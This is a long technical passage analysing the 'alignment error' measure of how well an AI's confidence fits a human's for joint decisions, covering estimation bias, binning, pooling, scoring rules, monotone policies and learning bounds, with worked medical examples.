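The appendix's rule for ignoring small cells is separate from the 30-case minimum in the same paper's experiments, which is meant to make the estimated frequencies more reliable. The income task has 2,941 predictions, or about 980 at each of the three human confidence levels. With α = 0.1 and eight bins, the appendix's rule would ignore cells of six cases or fewer, whereas the experiments ignored cells of up to 29 cases. The reported MAE is therefore neither the largest violation over all the data nor the smallest α for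 which the definition holds.

### What alignment error ignores

Alignment depends only on the order of the confidence values, so the size of the gap between H and A does not affect it. In the four-cell example, the MAE is 0.4 whether the doctor's "low" and "high" mean 0.40 and 0.60 or 0.05 and 0.95.

MAE and EAE also do not depend on how many cases each cell contains, once a cell is large enough to be included. The EAE is an average over pairs of cells, not over patients as "expected" might suggest, so a cell of 30 patients counts as much as a cell of 3,000. Expected calibration error, by contrast, weights each bin by its number of cases. Two hospitals with the same benefit rate in every cell would have the same alignment errors, even if one saw a patient from the cell causing the misalignment every day and the other saw one a year.

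Finally, the size of a violation does not show whether it could change a decision. Suppose treatment is worthwhile for patients with more than a 50% chance of benefit. Both violations in the example then matter, because the frequency falls from 0.6, where the doctor should treat, to 0.2 or 0.3, where the doctor should not. If the treatment had severe side effects and were worthwhile only above a 70% chance, the best rule would be to treat only when both confidences are high. Neither violation would affect that rule, though the MAE would still be 0.4. A drop from 51% to 49% is a violation of only two percentage points, but with a 50% cutoff it reverses the right decision, although the wrong decision would do little harm to any one patient.

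## How far can an alignment error computed from real answers be trusted?

The definitions of alignment error use true probabilities, but researchers only have counts, such as 18 patients out of 30 who benefited. Chance makes the observed frequency too high in some cells and too low in others. Because the maximum alignment error (MAE) is the largest drop between cells, it tends to come out too high, even when alignment is perfect.

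### Chance violations

Suppose a treatment helps half of a certain kind of patient. In a cell of 30 such patients, the observed frequency has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 0.09. The difference between two such cells has a standard error of about 0.13, so their observed frequencies will differ by at least 13 points about a third of the time, even though their true frequencies are the same.

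The MAE is the largest of many such differences, so chance can make its estimate large even when alignment is perfect. In their 2023 analysis, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez used 24 cells, which form 192 ordered pairs of different cells. If each cell held 30 patients and had a true frequency of 0.5, the true frequency would never drop, so alignment would be perfect and the true MAE would be zero. But if we split the cells into 12 ordered pairs that share no cells, the largest of the 12 chance drops would average about 1.63 standard errors, or 0.21. The estimated MAE also covers the other 180 pairs, so it would average at least 0.21. Its average couldn't exceed about 0.36, which is the average gap between the highest and lowest of the 24 observed frequencies.

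*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) proves the general result that the largest of several unbiased estimates is, on average, at least as large as the largest true value. The overestimate is largest when the true values are equal, as in this example. Van Hasselt also notes that no method of estimating a maximum is unbiased in general.

The bias is smaller when the outcome actually becomes more frequent as confidence rises, because chance must first cancel the rise. If the true frequency rose by 10 points within each of the 12 pairs, the lower limit would fall from 0.21 to about 0.10. Larger cells also reduce the bias, but slowly. If the true frequencies are equal, the lower limit drops below 0.05 only when each cell has more than 500 patients.

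The expected alignment error (EAE) has the same bias, because it counts chance drops but treats chance rises as zero. In the example with equal frequencies, it would average about 0.046. The highest EAE in the 2023 paper was 0.0090, so the bias in those data must be much smaller than in this worst case.

Researchers have studied this problem more closely for expected calibration error (ECE). In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 cases and 15 bins each time. The measured error was consistently well above its true value of zero. They also found that this bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. If the same holds for alignment, chance inflates the measured error of a well-aligned group more than that of a badly aligned one, making the two groups look more similar than they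 are.

### When many people answer the same questions

The calculations so far assume that every answer has its own independent outcome. But in the data for the 2023 analysis, each task had only about 32 questions. The income task has 2,941 answers, or about 92 for each person whose income the participants guessed. All the answers about one person share the same outcome, because that person either earned more than $50,000 or did not. If a cell contains hundreds of answers about only four people, its frequency has a standard error of up to 0.25 as an estimate for people in general.

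If the 2,941 outcomes were independent and spread evenly over 24 cells, chance alone would produce an average MAE of at most about 0.18, so the income task's MAE of 0.298 would be fairly good evidence of misalignment. But the outcomes are the incomes of only 32 people, so a few surprising ones could produce that figure, and a different 32 people might give a much lower one. The painting task's MAE was only 0.058, which could easily be due to chance even if all the outcomes were independent.

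The card game avoids part of this problem because its designers know how many red cards each pile contains. When Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez adjusted the AI's figures for one group, they averaged the piles' true fractions of red cards instead of the colours drawn, because the fractions give more reliable estimates from few rounds. If they computed the alignment errors the same way, that would explain why the group with unskewed cards had an MAE of only 0.06 with about 40 rounds per cell. Drawn colours would usually give a higher figure, since the difference between two such cells has a standard error of about 0.11. Doctors can't use true fractions, because they only learn whether each patient benefited.

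### Telling a real violation from a chance one

One remedy is to find out how large an MAE chance would produce if alignment were perfect. Statisticians do something similar for calibration. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) plots a band containing 90% of the curves that a calibrated forecaster would produce, so that readers can see which departures are too large to be estimation noise. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) gives an algorithm for such bands, which recomputes the curve for many simulated sets of outcomes. For alignment, the procedure could be:

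1. Find the frequencies closest to the observed ones that contain no violation.
2. Keep the number of cases in each cell, and draw new outcomes at random using those frequencies.
3. Compute the MAE of the simulated data.
4. Repeat the last two steps several thousand times, and see how often the simulated MAE is as large as the observed one.

The first step is a form of isotonic regression, which *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) uses to draw calibration curves. It merges groups that are in the wrong order and gives them their average frequency. In the earlier example with four cells of 100 patients, the benefit rates were 0.6, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The first three are out of order, so the fitted frequency for each is their average, 0.37, and the fourth stays at 0.9. The simulated MAE then averages about 0.04 and exceeds 0.15 less than 3% of the time. The observed MAE of 0.4 is therefore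 very unlikely to be due to chance. With ten patients per cell, the simulated average would be about 0.13, and an MAE of 0.4 would be much weaker evidence against chance.

The result depends on which aligned frequencies the researcher simulates. Giving every cell the same frequency produces more chance violations than using the fitted frequencies, so it is a stricter test. If many people answered the same questions, the simulation should also draw one outcome per question, not one per answer.

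The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the observed cases, is not a substitute. It treats the observed frequencies as the truth, so any chance violations are built into it. Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen (2009), in *Intersection Bounds*, point out that it does not generally give valid results for maxima of this kind. They instead correct each estimate for its imprecision before taking the maximum. If D is the observed drop for a pair and s is its standard error, the corrected maximum is:

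$$\max_{\text{pairs}} \left( D - k\,s \right)$$

Here k is a critical value that depends on how many comparisons there are and how they are related. *Testing Identifying Assumptions in Parametric Separable Models* (2024) uses this correction to test whether a maximum is greater than zero, and a test of perfect alignment has the same form. Without the correction, the test would find violations too often. With k = 3, for example, a drop between two cells with frequencies near one half would have to exceed 0.39 to count as evidence of misalignment if each cell had 30 cases, or 0.12 if each had 300. In the four-cell example, the corrected maximum is still 0.21.

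Another option is to split the data, find the pair with the largest drop in one half, and measure that pair's drop in the other half. The second measurement isn't inflated by the luck that made the pair stand out, but it tends to be too low because the chosen pair may not have the largest true drop. In a test van Hasselt describes, a classifier's true error rate was 50%. Taking the lowest estimate among several settings gave 41.7%, while a held-out estimate gave 54.2%. Reporting both the ordinary and the split-data estimates of the MAE would be useful, since the first errs upwards on average and the second downwards. If questions repeat, no question should appear in both halves, because the same surprising outcome could then produce the violation twice.

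### Bins and sparse cells

The alignment error can change substantially with the choice of bins. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, finer bins more than doubled the MAE on the income task and raised it from 0.058 to 0.108 on the painting task. Finer bins can uncover real violations, but they also leave fewer answers in each cell and create more pairs to compare. Which of these effects caused the increases can't be determined from the MAEs alone.

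Calibration curves have the same problem. In an example from *Calibrate* (2022), going from eight to ten bins substantially changes the curve for a model trained on breast cancer data. Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins with the least bias grows with the sample size, and that bins with equal numbers of cases give less biased results than bins of equal width. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive upper limits on the bias for both kinds of bin, and a number of bins that minimises those limits. These results apply to bins based on one confidence value, so they are only a rough guide when cells combine two.

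Roelofs and colleagues also propose using as many bins as possible while the calibration curve still rises steadily. The rule makes sense if, as they assume, a model's true curve never falls, because any dip must then come from limited data or a mismatch between datasets. It would be useless for alignment, because it would choose bins that hide the drops the MAE is meant to measure.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026) explain in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of ECE without assumptions about the data, however large the sample. A binned error can be zero even for a badly calibrated model, if overestimates and underestimates cancel within each bin. Instead of using bins, they sort cases by predicted probability and compare each case with its neighbour. This method doesn't carry over directly to alignment, because cases with two confidence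 values have no single order. An MAE from binned data is best understood as the error for those particular bins.

The choice of which outcome to call "positive" can also affect the MAE. In the painting and city tasks, participants chose between two options, neither of which was naturally a "yes". Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore decided at random, for each question, which option would be Y = 1. Reversing that choice for a single question turns a confidence of 80% into 20% and a positive outcome into a negative one, so the answers to that question move to different cells. A new random assignment could give a different MAE from the same answers. Researchers could repeat the assignment many times and report the range of results.

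Setting a minimum cell size removes the noisiest frequencies, but it often also removes the most interesting cases, those in which the human and the AI disagree. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients. The doctor and the classifier both have low confidence for 480 of them and high confidence for another 480. They disagree about the other 40, with 20 in each direction. A minimum of 30 patients per cell removes both cells in which they disagree. Only one pair of cells is left to compare, and it shows no violation as long as patients benefit more often when both confidences are high. The MAE would then be zero, but it would describe only the patients for whom the classifier confirmed the doctor's view.

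### Pooling different people

Most studies combine answers from many people, who may use the confidence scale differently. Suppose a cautious but skilled doctor never goes beyond "low" and "high", while a bold but less skilled doctor uses only "very low" and "very high". They see similar patients, and the AI's confidence is the same for every patient. The table shows how often patients benefited at each level of the doctors' confidence.

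| | Very low | Low | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious doctor | | 20% | 80% | |
| Bold doctor | 40% | | | 60% |
| Both together | 40% | 20% | 80% | 60% |

For each doctor separately, benefit is more frequent when confidence is higher. In the pooled data, however, the benefit rate falls by 20 percentage points from "very low" to "low" confidence, and again from "high" to "very high". Pooling creates an MAE of 0.20, even though the AI is perfectly aligned with each doctor.

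Pooling can also hide a violation. Suppose one doctor's patients benefit 60% of the time when the doctor's confidence is low and 40% when it is high, while another doctor's rates are 20% and 80%. If the two doctors have the same number of patients at each confidence level, the pooled rates are 40% and 60%, which rise with confidence even though the first doctor's rates fall.

Most experiments collect too few answers to solve this by computing a separate error for each person. Participants in the 2023 data gave about 32 answers each on average. In the card game, even with only two levels of human confidence and two of AI confidence, each participant would have just six rounds per cell, and the difference between two such cells has a standard error of up to 0.29. Collecting thirty answers per cell from each participant would take 120 rounds with four cells and 720 with 24, assuming the answers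 spread evenly. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez did not measure how consistent individual participants were, partly because each played too few rounds.

Ranking each person's answers against their other answers before pooling partly solves this problem. In the table, the doctors' lower levels would form one group and their upper levels another. If the doctors saw equal numbers of patients at each level, the pooled rates would be 30% and 70%, with no violation. However, this would measure alignment with people's relative confidence, and it only works if everyone judged similar cases.

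Excluding participants also affects how much the remaining ones differ in how they use the confidence scale. The card game included three test rounds with piles that were 0%, 75% and 100% red. The researchers excluded anyone whose confidence was more than one standard deviation from the average in at least two of these rounds, which removed 61 of the 401 participants in the main groups. This probably removed people who weren't paying attention, but it may also have removed some who understood the game but used the scale unusually.

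### Rounding and answers of exactly 50

People often give round numbers, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez cite behavioural studies in which people used only a few distinct levels of confidence. If many answers fall on a boundary between bins, the choice of which bin includes the boundary can move a large share of the data. The card game's four bins were 0–25, 26–50, 50–75 and 76–100. A participant who was 75% sure of black, and so answered 25, went into the outermost bin, while one who was 75% sure of red went into the bin next to the middle. A simple check of whether this matters would be to move all the answers of exactly 25 or 75 to the neighbouring bin and recompute the error.

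An answer of 50 is harder to interpret because it may mean that the person thinks red and black are equally likely, or only that they don't know. Sorting these answers by the guessed colour, as in the card game, avoids putting them all on one side. But if the guess was no better than a coin toss, these answers add random cases to both middle bins and make the bins' frequencies more alike. Researchers could instead give 50 its own bin if there are enough such answers.

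Rounding the AI's figures to whole percentages did no harm in the card game, because the 12 values, all multiples of 1/13, remained distinct. Rounding to the nearest 10% would have left only nine distinct values. For example, 15% and 23% would both have become 20%.

### Careless answers and honest ones

Careless answers affect the alignment error more than exaggerated ones. If everyone overstates their confidence in the same way, the order of their answers and the alignment error stay the same, as long as the bins adjust. Careless answers put cases in the wrong cells. Suppose that in the four-cell example, a random 20% of the doctor's "low" ratings should have been "high", and vice versa. At an AI confidence of 0.4, the benefit rates would change from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.52 and 0.28, and the MAE would fall from 0.40 to 0.24. Noise in people's answers can therefore hide misalignment. Noise from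 small samples makes misalignment look larger, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

Participants in the card game had little financial reason to report their confidence carefully, because only their final guesses affected their pay. But their first ratings clustered around the percentage of red cards they had seen, which suggests that they took the question seriously.

A proper scoring rule rewards people for stating the probability they actually believe. The best known is the quadratic rule, also called the Brier score. If q is the stated probability, the person receives:

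$$S = 1 - (Y - q)^2$$

If a participant believes the true probability is p and answers q, their expected score is 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². Only (q − p)² depends on the answer, so the expected score is highest when q = p. The table shows the scores for a participant who believes the chance of red is 70%.

| Stated probability of red | Score if red | Score if black | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
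| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 80% | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Some plausible rewards lack this property. If the person instead received 1 − |Y − q|, they would earn 0.58 on average by stating 70% and 0.70 by stating 100%, so anyone who thought red was more likely would earn the most by claiming certainty.

Proper scoring rules have limits, some of which the table shows. The penalty for a small misstatement is tiny. If a full score were worth £0.12, as a point was in the card game, someone who was 70% confident but reported 80% would lose about a tenth of a penny on average. People who dislike risk may also prefer to report 50%, which guarantees a score of 0.75, rather than an honest 70%, which scores only 0.51 if they are wrong. Researchers can reduce this problem by letting the score set the chance of winning a fixed prize. If researchers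 also pay for correct guesses, participants could use one payment to insure against losing the other, so it is better to pay for one randomly chosen answer. Participants must also understand the rule, or at least believe that honest reports earn the most. And a scoring rule only rewards people for reporting their beliefs, which may be badly calibrated.

### Does asking for confidence change the decision?

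Asking people for an answer and a confidence rating first may change the decisions that researchers want to study, though Steyvers and Kumar's review found mixed results on whether committing to an answer improves those decisions. The card game can't show whether asking first has an effect, because every participant rated their confidence before each guess. The guessing screen also displayed that rating, which may have made guesses more consistent with ratings. The researchers took this consistency as a sign that participants were behaving rationally.

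Any effect of asking for ratings is less of a problem for comparisons between the groups, since they all answered the same questions, than for predictions about workplaces where nobody asks for a rating. Researchers could measure the effect by asking a random half of the participants only for their guesses. They should also check whether the alignment error differs between early and late rounds, because people's confidence can drift towards the AI's as they work with it.

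### What a study should report

The most useful thing researchers can publish is the raw data, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez did for the card game. Each row should identify the participant, the question and the round, and give the unrounded confidence, the first guess, the AI's displayed confidence and the outcome. Other researchers can then try different bins, resample whole participants or questions, and simulate their own baseline.

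If privacy rules prevent this, as they might with medical records, a table of cells is the next best thing. For each cell, it should give the number of answers, participants, distinct questions and positive outcomes, including for cells that the main analysis leaves out. The paper should also state:

- the exact bin boundaries, including where answers on a boundary go, and whether the researchers chose them before seeing the results
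- how they decided which outcome was positive
- the minimum cell size, and the share of answers it removed
- the number that the EAE divides by
- which pair of cells produced the MAE, with the standard error of the difference
- the MAE that chance would produce under perfect alignment, and how they simulated it
- the wording of the confidence question, what participants earned money for, and whom the researchers excluded

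Knowing which pair of cells produced the result can change how readers interpret it, but this detail is easy to leave out. When the frequencies are near one half, a drop of 0.2 between two cells of 30 answers each is about one and a half standard errors, and the largest of many comparisons will often be that big by chance. The same drop between two cells of 500 answers each is more than six standard errors, if the answers concern different questions.

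## Why can a calibrated AI still lead a sensible person to worse decisions?

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) argue that people lean further towards "yes" as either their own confidence or the AI's rises. Even with a calibrated AI, this can be a poor way to use the two numbers. An alignment violation would do no harm if people instead knew what every combination of the two meant and decided accordingly. "Worse" here means worse than the best possible use of the same two numbers, not necessarily worse than deciding without the AI.

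### The argument

A sensible doctor who would treat a patient when human confidence is H = 0.60 and AI confidence is A = 0.40 would surely also treat one when H = 0.60 and A = 0.80. A decision rule with this property, called a monotone policy, never switches from yes to no when one confidence rises and the other does not fall.

The next premise is that calibration holds only on average over the doctor's confidence. If the classifier is calibrated, then for every value a that it displays:

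$$\sum_{h} P(H=h \mid A=a)\; P(Y=1 \mid H=h, A=a) \;=\; a$$

Calibration fixes the weighted average of the frequencies in the cells at A = a, but not the frequency in any one cell. In the four-cell example, among patients at A = 0.6, 30% benefit if the doctor's confidence is low and 90% benefit if it is high. The average is 60%, as calibration requires, but it would also be 60% if the frequency were 60% in both cells.

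The best decision, however, depends on the frequency in the patient's own cell. Let u(t, y) be the payoff when the decision is t (1 for treating) and the outcome is y. Treating a patient who would benefit gains G₁ = u(1,1) − u(0,1) over not treating, and sparing a patient who would not benefit gains G₀ = u(0,0) − u(1,0). Both gains are positive. If a fraction p of the patients in a cell benefit, the doctor should treat them when p·G₁ is greater than (1 − p)·G₀, which means when

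$$p \;>\; \frac{G_0}{G_0 + G_1}$$

If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, both gains are 1 and the cutoff is 50%. If withholding a useless treatment gains 7 and giving a useful one gains 3, the cutoff is 70%.

With a 50% cutoff, the best rule in the example is to treat patients when both confidences are low (60% benefit) or both are high (90%), but not when one is low and the other is high. This rule is not monotone, because when the doctor is doubtful, it switches from "treat" to "don't treat" as the classifier's confidence rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

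Such a pattern could arise if the doctor and the classifier have different information that interacts. Suppose the classifier uses a genetic test showing which patients are sensitive to a drug, and only the doctor notices signs of poor kidney function, which makes the drug build up in the body. Sensitive patients with healthy kidneys do very well, but those with poor kidneys get too much of the drug. Insensitive patients with healthy kidneys get too little, while in those with poor kidneys the drug builds up to a useful level. The classifier is right, on average, to give sensitive patients a higher value, and the doctor is right, on average, to be less hopeful about patients with poor kidneys. Neither takes into account that sensitivity is a bad sign in patients with poor kidneys, and that poor kidney function is a good sign in insensitive patients.

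### What a monotone policy costs

Four cells allow 16 rules, but only six are monotone. The table compares those six with the best rule, using the 400 patients from the example.

| Rule | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 50% |
| Treat if both confidences are high | 70% |
| Treat if the classifier's confidence is high | 60% |
| Treat if the doctor's confidence is high | 55% |
| Treat if either confidence is high | 45% |
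| Treat everybody | 50% |
| Best rule: treat if both are high or both are low | 75% |

The best monotone policy is right 70% of the time, five percentage points below the best rule. The whole loss comes from the 100 patients for whom both confidences are low. Sixty of them would benefit from treatment, but a monotone policy can't treat this group without treating everyone else.

The doctor alone would be right 55% of the time, so the classifier still helps considerably if the doctor treats only when both are hopeful. But treating whenever either is hopeful is also a monotone policy, and a doctor who follows it is right only 45% of the time, which is worse than ignoring the classifier. The 2023 argument is about the best result a monotone policy can reach, not which monotone policy a person will adopt.

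### The two theorems

The example is an instance of the paper's impossibility result. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are distributions of cases for which the AI is perfectly calibrated but every monotone policy has a lower expected payoff than the best policy, so a person who stays within monotone policies cannot match the best policy through skill or practice. The theorem does not establish how common such distributions are.

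Their second theorem is more encouraging. If the AI's confidence is α-aligned with the person's, some monotone policy comes close to the best one:

$$\text{best payoff} - \text{best monotone payoff} \;\le\; \alpha \left[\, G_1 + \tfrac{3}{2}\, G_0 \,\right]$$

Under perfect alignment α is 0, so some monotone policy is as good as any policy can be.

The bound is very loose for larger values of α. With payoffs of 1 and 0, it limits the loss to 2.5 times α. In the four-cell example α is 0.4, so the bound is 1, the difference between always being right and always being wrong, while the actual loss is 0.05. The loss can never exceed 0.5 anyway, because treating everybody and treating nobody are both monotone, and one of them must be right at least half the time. The bound therefore adds no information once α reaches 0.2, which was the MAE of the card-game group with skewed cards. For the group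 with unskewed cards, whose MAE was 0.06, the bound is 0.15.

When α is the MAE, a tighter limit holds: the loss is at most the MAE. The best rule can be made monotone either by treating every cell that lies above a treated cell or by no longer treating any cell that lies below an untreated one. Any cell whose decision changes must have a frequency within the MAE of the cutoff, because it forms an ordered pair with a cell on the other side. With payoffs of 1 and 0, changing the decision for patients whose chance of benefit is d away from 50% lowers the expected payoff by 2d per patient. The first change affects only untreated patients and the second only treated ones, so at least one of them affects no more than half of all patients. The loss is therefore at most half of 2 × MAE. This limit is 0.4 in the example, eight times the actual loss, because the loss can only get close to the limit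 when many patients are in cells far on the wrong side of the cutoff.

The theorem establishes that people lose little by following a monotone policy when the AI is nearly aligned. It can't be used to predict which of two badly aligned AIs will lead to the larger loss. The theorem only sets an upper limit on the loss that is proportional to the MAE, although Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez describe the loss itself as "proportional to" the MAE in the introduction to their card-game paper. In the four-cell example with a 70% cutoff, the best rule is monotone, so the loss is zero even though the MAE is 0.4.

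Alignment also can't explain every case in which a calibrated display isn't the best one. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, which they call an initial exploration, that people's final answers could improve when the screen showed an AI as more confident than it was, even if the original AI was well calibrated. If such a change keeps the AI's confidence values in the same order, it doesn't change the cells, the alignment error or the best payoff a monotone policy can reach. Any improvement must then come from people choosing a better policy, perhaps because they had been giving the AI too little weight.

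### Would a sensible person follow a monotone policy?

By the usual standard of decision theory, a rational person chooses whatever has the highest expected payoff. A rational doctor who knew the four-cell table would therefore use the rule that is right 75% of the time, even though it isn't monotone, and insisting on a monotone policy would be a mistake. When Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call monotone policies "rational", they must have in mind a person who knows that higher confidence generally means better odds but doesn't know the frequency in each cell.

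They defend this by arguing that people are unlikely to find the best policy when it isn't monotone, because they would have to trust the AI more in some cases where its confidence is lower. The 24 cells in the 2023 analysis allow about 16.8 million different rules, but only 165 are monotone, so a person who considers only the monotone ones has far less to learn and will do well if the AI is aligned.

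The defence is weaker when there are few cells. A doctor who recorded 30 patients in each of the four cells would probably see that doubtful patients do worse at A = 0.6 than at A = 0.4, since a difference of 30 points is about two and a half standard errors. That takes only 120 patients, though the doctor would also need to know which untreated patients would have benefited. In the card game, each participant played 24 rounds, but collecting 30 cases in each cell would take well over 1,000.

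For the painting, sarcasm, city and income tasks, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez averaged how far people revised their confidence at each combination of human and AI confidence. The average revision rose with the AI's confidence in all four tasks, whatever people's initial confidence, even in tasks where the outcome did not become steadily more likely as the AI's confidence rose. In the card game, too, participants' final guesses leaned more towards red, on average, as either their own confidence or the AI's rose. Steyvers and Kumar's review reports that people adopt an AI's answer more readily when its confidence is high, and that the difference between its confidence and their own also affects whether they rely on it.

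These findings are averages over many people, some of whom may have learned an exception or ignored the AI. Participants also had no table of outcomes for each cell. The findings support the premise as a description of how people behave without such a table, which is enough for the argument. If a hospital gave its doctors the frequencies or trained them on the exceptions, the premise might no longer hold, and misalignment would then harm their decisions much less.

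### Four tasks compared

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested their theory on data that Vodrahalli and colleagues had collected. The full dataset contains 34,783 predictions by 1,088 people, who came from several countries and were told different things about how accurate the advice was. To remove those differences, the reanalysis used only the 15,063 predictions by the 471 participants in the United States who had been told that the advice was 80% accurate.

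For each task, the researchers computed the alignment error, ECE and AUC of the AI's confidence and of people's confidence before and after they saw the AI's.

| Task | MAE | ECE | AUC: AI alone | AUC: people before | AUC: people after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.013 | 0.066 | 0.844 | 0.790 | 0.847 |
| Paintings | 0.058 | 0.084 | 0.867 | 0.727 | 0.820 |
| Sarcasm | 0.224 | 0.085 | 0.899 | 0.825 | 0.865 |
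| Incomes | 0.298 | 0.109 | 0.800 | 0.773 | 0.799 |

Alignment error (MAE) varies much more between tasks than calibration error (ECE) does. The painting and sarcasm tasks have almost the same calibration error, but the alignment error is nearly four times as high for sarcasm. In every task, people improved after seeing the AI's confidence, but they did better than the AI only on cities, which had the lowest alignment error. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez take this as support for their theory, since a person who combines two sources of information well should beat either source alone.

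The support for this is weak. People beat the AI by only 0.003 on cities and fell short of it by 0.001 on incomes, the task with the worst alignment. On paintings, which had the second-lowest alignment error, they fell short by 0.047, the largest gap of the four tasks. If alignment were the main influence on how people compare with the AI, they should have fallen further short on incomes than on paintings.

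The improvement over people's first answers fits the theory more closely. The gains were 0.093 on paintings, 0.057 on cities, 0.040 on sarcasm and 0.026 on incomes, so the two best-aligned tasks had the largest gains. But with only four tasks, an ordering at least this close to the predicted one would arise by chance one time in six. The AI's advantage over unaided people, which was largest on paintings (0.140) and smallest on incomes (0.027), predicts the gains equally well. People have more to gain from advice that is much better than their own judgment, whatever the alignment.

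The tasks also differ in many other ways, including whether people looked at pictures, read text or studied a table of facts, and how much they already knew. Four data points are too few to separate the effect of alignment from these differences. Each task's alignment error was also calculated from only about 32 questions. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that they did not show that better alignment improves decisions within any one task, and they advise treating their conclusions with caution until an experiment shows this.

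For paintings, sarcasm and incomes, the frequency of the outcome does not rise steadily with the AI's confidence. The paper concludes that any policy based on people's revised confidence must be suboptimal on these tasks, but this is true only if a drop in frequency crosses the cutoff implied by the payoffs. AUC combines the results for all cutoffs, so it can include losses from drops that would not affect a particular decision.

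### Learning from repeated decisions

A person who makes the same kind of decision many times might gradually learn how much to rely on the AI's confidence. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* examines how quickly this learning could happen. In its model, a learner faces T cases in sequence and, for each one, sees H and A, decides, and then finds out the outcome. Performance is measured by regret, the total payoff lost compared with using the best rule from the start.

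The model assumes that the learner finds out the outcome whatever the decision. This holds for a doctor who starts antibiotics before the laboratory finishes testing the bacteria, since the test result arrives either way. It doesn't hold in the standard example of a doctor deciding whether to treat, because nobody finds out whether an untreated patient would have benefited. The paper leaves that harder case to future work.

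Without any assumption about alignment, no method can guarantee expected regret below the order of √(|𝓗|·|𝓐|·T), where |𝓗| and |𝓐| count the possible human and AI confidence values. Under perfect alignment, the learner needs only one cutoff on the AI's confidence for each level of human confidence, and the paper's method keeps expected regret to the order of √(|𝓗|·T·log T). It finds the cutoffs as follows:

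1. When a new case arrives, collect all earlier cases with the same human confidence.
2. For each possible cutoff, calculate the average payoff it would have earned on those cases.
3. Take the cutoff with the highest average, and say "yes" if the AI's confidence is above it.
4. Record the outcome, and repeat with the next case.

The second formula does not include the number of AI values because each earlier case provides information about every cutoff, not just its own cell. The proof uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far an observed distribution can differ from the true one at all points at once, however many there are. In both formulas, regret can grow in proportion to √T, ignoring the logarithm. Four times as many decisions would then roughly double the total regret and halve the average regret per decision.

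These formulas describe how regret grows over the long run, and they give weaker guarantees for realistic numbers of decisions. Ignoring constants, the second is smaller than the first only while log T is less than |𝓐|, which for 12 AI values means up to about 163,000 decisions. The constants are also large enough that, with four levels of human confidence, the limit on regret in the paper's proof exceeds T until T reaches about 8,800. Payoffs in the proof lie between 0 and 1, so regret can never exceed T, and the limit rules nothing out before that point.

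The paper also states a bound of order √(T log T), in which the number of human confidence levels, |𝓗|, disappears too. This requires √|𝓗| to be at most a constant times log T. But substituting that condition into the last line of the proof gives √T · log T, which is somewhat larger, though it still does not contain |𝓗|.

### Tests of the learning methods

For a few thousand decisions, the experiments are better evidence than the bounds. The researchers ran the cutoff method on eight existing datasets, one for each of the four tasks and one for each of four groups from the card game, including a group for which they had adjusted the AI's confidence. Each dataset had between 1,896 and 4,701 answers. They put the answers in random order 100 times, gave the learner 1 point for each right decision and took away 1 for each wrong one. They compared the method with a baseline that learned each cell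 separately, and with two established methods that also assume outcomes become more likely as the AI's confidence rises.

None of the eight datasets was perfectly aligned, but on seven of them all three methods that use this assumption learned the best policy and had lower regret than the baseline. The exception was the income task, where high incomes did not become steadily more frequent as the AI's confidence rose, even among answers with the same level of human confidence.

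The method would fail this way in the four-cell example. Among patients the doctor is hopeful about, it would learn to treat only those at A = 0.6, which is right 85% of the time. Among patients the doctor is doubtful about, treating nobody is right 55% of the time, treating everybody 45%, and treating only those at A = 0.6 35%, so the method would settle on treating nobody. Overall it would be right 70% of the time, the same as the best monotone policy, and more experience would not improve it. The baseline would learn more slowly at first but eventually find the rule that is right 75% of the time, which means about 50 more correct decisions per 1,000 patients.

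An appendix gives an upper bound on this permanent loss, of the same kind as the bound in the 2023 theorem. With payoffs of 1 and −1, the bound is five times the MAE. On the income task, the MAE was 0.673 with the bins used in these tests, so the bound is about 3.4 per decision, which is more than the difference of 2 between a right decision and a wrong one.

The successes on the other seven datasets are not quite evidence for alignment either. According to the paper, the methods only require outcomes to become more likely with the AI's confidence *within* each level of human confidence, so violations between levels don't affect them. Suppose that in the four-cell example, patients the doctor is doubtful about benefited 60% of the time at A = 0.4 and 70% of the time at A = 0.6. The MAE would still be 0.4, because at A = 0.4 the frequency drops from 60% to 20% as the doctor becomes more hopeful.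 The method would still find the best rule, which is to treat all the doubtful patients but only those at A = 0.6 among the hopeful ones. A doctor following a monotone policy could not use that rule, because at A = 0.4 it treats the patients the doctor is doubtful about but not those the doctor is more hopeful about.

The learner in these proofs and tests is an algorithm. The paper describes its algorithms as a way to understand how complex the learning problem is, not as replacements for a human decision-maker. The algorithm recalls every earlier case exactly and recalculates every cutoff each time, and it learned from thousands of answers pooled from hundreds of people. No person in these tests learned from the AI, so we still don't know whether alignment helps people learn faster.

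## How can alignment be varied by changing the evidence people see?

The four tasks in the 2023 analysis differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of alignment. That requires a single task in which alignment changes but the AI does not. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez built their card game for this purpose. In three of its groups, participants played the same types of card pile and got the same AI confidence for each. The groups differed only in which cards from the pile they saw, and so in how confident they were before the AI's confidence appeared. (A fourth group saw adjusted AI confidence.)

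### One round of the game

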